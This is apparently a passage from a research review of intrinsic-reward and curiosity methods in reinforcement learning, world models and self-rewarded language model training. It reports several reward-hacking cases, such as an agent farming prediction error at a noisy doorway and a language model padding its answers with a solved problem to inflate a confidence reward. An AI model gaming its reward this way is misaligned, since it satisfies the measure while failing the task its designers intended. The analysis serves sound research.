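Burda and colleagues trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge using the game score plus an RND bonus, which rewards unfamiliar images. The agents had no world model to exploit. Once they had collected all the points they could reliably get, many of them began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall!, another Atari game, did similar things.

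Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to survive. An agent that often dies near a skull collects few images of itself there, so the RND predictor remains inaccurate on them. The setup may also have reduced the penalty for dying, because the bonus continued to count after a game over and an agent with few points left to win had little score to lose.

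The bonus worked as specified in this case, since images of narrow escapes were rare in the agent's experience. The case is a weak example of reward hacking because the agent had already collected its points and mainly lost time it could have used to look for a way into the last room of the level.

The same study contains a clearer conflict with the task. Another agent received a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, instead of the RND bonus. By the end of training in Montezuma's Revenge, it was going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, so an agent near the boundary couldn't predict whether it would end up in the next room. The doorway therefore kept producing prediction errors that earned the bonus, as a noisy television would. This agent averaged 400 points, while PPO without any bonus averaged 2,497.

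This bonus also worked as written, but it led to reward hacking, and the agent did much worse at the task than it would have without the bonus.

### Two curious Pong players

In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues also had curious agents control both paddles in the video game Pong, because the usual opponent, a program with a fixed strategy, could account for some of what a curious agent learns. The two agents shared the first layers of one network and had separate outputs for their actions. Their only reward was prediction error.

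The rallies grew longer during training until they reached a limit of the program that runs the game. The background then began to change colour at random, the game stopped responding to the paddles, and the policy broke down.

This counts as reward hacking only if the players failed at a task, and nobody had given them one. The score was meaningless because one agent played both sides. Neither side gained anything by beating the other, and a missed ball returns the game to a familiar starting position, which earns little curiosity reward, so both sides benefited from keeping the ball in play. The players would have failed if their task had been to win points, but they did very well at returning the ball reliably.

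The simplest explanation for the randomly changing colours is that the players learned to keep the ball in play and ran into a software fault. The colours are hard to predict, so they could have become a source of reward, but there is no recorded evidence that the players prolonged rallies to reach them.

### Novelty that comes from the world model

An agent that acts on latent states can also receive a novelty reward for changes in its own representations. Mantiuk and colleagues observed this in DreamerV3 agents that explored small grid worlds. The random part of DreamerV3's latent state consists of variables with a limited number of values, so the researchers could count how often each combination occurred. With N(z) as the number of times the agent had been in latent state z, the reward was:

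r = −log (N(z) / total count)

The agent with this reward had the least varied observations and actions of any in these experiments. The researchers attribute this to a few variables in the latent state that kept changing as the world model trained. Each change produced a combination with a low count, even in places the agent had visited many times. Suppose the agent has spent 1,000 of its 10,000 steps in one corner. If the corner always had the same latent state, the reward there would be ln 10, or about 2.3. If the world model starts representing the corner with a new latent state, which the agent has been in only once, the reward is ln 10,000, or about 9.2.

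When rewards are high everywhere, an agent has little to gain by going anywhere else, so this one didn't need to find an exploit. The formula counted latent states, as written, but the designers wanted the agent to explore the grid. Of these intrinsic-reward cases, this one is the closest to a Dreamer agent exploring without a task, because the problem comes from computing the reward on latent states that are still changing.

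In grids where walls moved at random, an agent rewarded for information gain had varied observations but rarely reached the goal, because it kept watching the walls. Varied observations are therefore not a reliable sign of useful exploration.

### Whether seeking errors corrects them

A policy that exploits a world model's errors and a policy that explores them can reach the same states, but the model can correct those errors if the agent then gathers data there. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a robot can reach through the closed front of a drawer. A task policy trained in a frozen model learns to reach through it, because nothing in its training contradicts the prediction. An exploration policy is rewarded for reaching for the same spot because the predictors give different outputs for what lies behind the front. When the robot tries it, its hand stops at the drawer. This attempt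 enters the replay buffer, the model learns that the front is solid, and the exploration reward disappears.

A task policy can also correct the model if the agent keeps acting and retraining. In the battle game of *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, adding games played by the current policy to the model's training data raised the actual win rate by 9.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 3.5 to 14.7. But a task policy mainly corrects errors that make the model too optimistic, because it steers the agent toward high predicted reward. If the model wrongly predicts that a drawer is empty, the agent has no reason to open it under the task policy, so the error remains. A disagreement reward doesn't depend on whether the expected result is good or bad, so it can lead the agent to find both overly optimistic and overly pessimistic errors.

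Methods that train in a fixed model often penalise uncertainty, because the policy can't check whether an uncertain prediction is right. Exploration policies have an advantage here because the agent will check the prediction in its next episodes, so Plan2Explore uses uncertainty as a reward.

Imagined states that the agent can't reach are the hardest test of this argument. In Keller and colleagues' setup, such a state can receive a high reward simply because the networks that compute the reward were never trained on anything similar.

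Sometimes the attempt to reach such a state still corrects the model, as with the imagined space behind the drawer front.

Other unreachable states may be harder to remove. Suppose that over ten imagined steps, the position of a robot's arm becomes a blend of two poses, with only a tiny error at each step. The predictors disagree about the blend, so the policy learns the actions that lead to it. When the robot carries out these actions, its arm ends up in an ordinary pose. The new data train the model on ordinary poses, where its one-step predictions were already good, but the predictors get no data on the blend because it never occurs. The false reward could therefore keep misdirecting the policy through many rounds of data collection.

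Dreamer's short imagined sequences limit this problem, but 15 steps may be enough for errors to build up, and the critic can carry a false reward back to earlier states. To measure the problem, researchers could compare the intrinsic reward predicted in imagination with the reward for the states the policy actually reaches. If the gap shrinks as the model retrains, that would support the argument that exploration corrects its own errors, while a constant gap would suggest that the rewarded states exist only in imagination.

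The novelty agent in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid worlds is a different exception because its reward came from changes in the latent states during training. Collecting more data and retraining could therefore produce new reward instead of using up the old. Errors correct themselves only if the agent can reach the place where the model is wrong, can learn what happens there, and computes its reward from a reasonably stable representation.

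### Language models rewarded for their own certainty

Some researchers also train language models on rewards that the models compute themselves. These systems have no separate world model, and they reward certainty rather than exploration. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presented Intuitor, which rewards a model for confidence in its own answers to mathematics problems. Confidence is how far the model's probabilities for each next token are from equal, averaged over the answer. Models trained with Intuitor did about as well on mathematics tests as models trained using correct answers, and better on programming tasks.

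Zhao and colleagues also tried computing the confidence reward with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the reward, but accuracy collapsed. The exploit didn't appear when the current version of the model computed the confidence. As with a frozen world model, training had exploited a weakness that went uncorrected because the network was fixed.

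Updating the network that computes the reward isn't enough, however, if no information comes from outside. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded a model for giving the most common answer among its own attempts. Accuracy improved at first but collapsed after long training. The model had learned to give the same answer to every question, which guaranteed that its attempts agreed.

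*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found a similar rise and fall with several rewards of this kind. According to its analysis, they all increase the probability of answers the model already favours. This improves accuracy when those answers are mostly correct and reduces it when they are mostly wrong.
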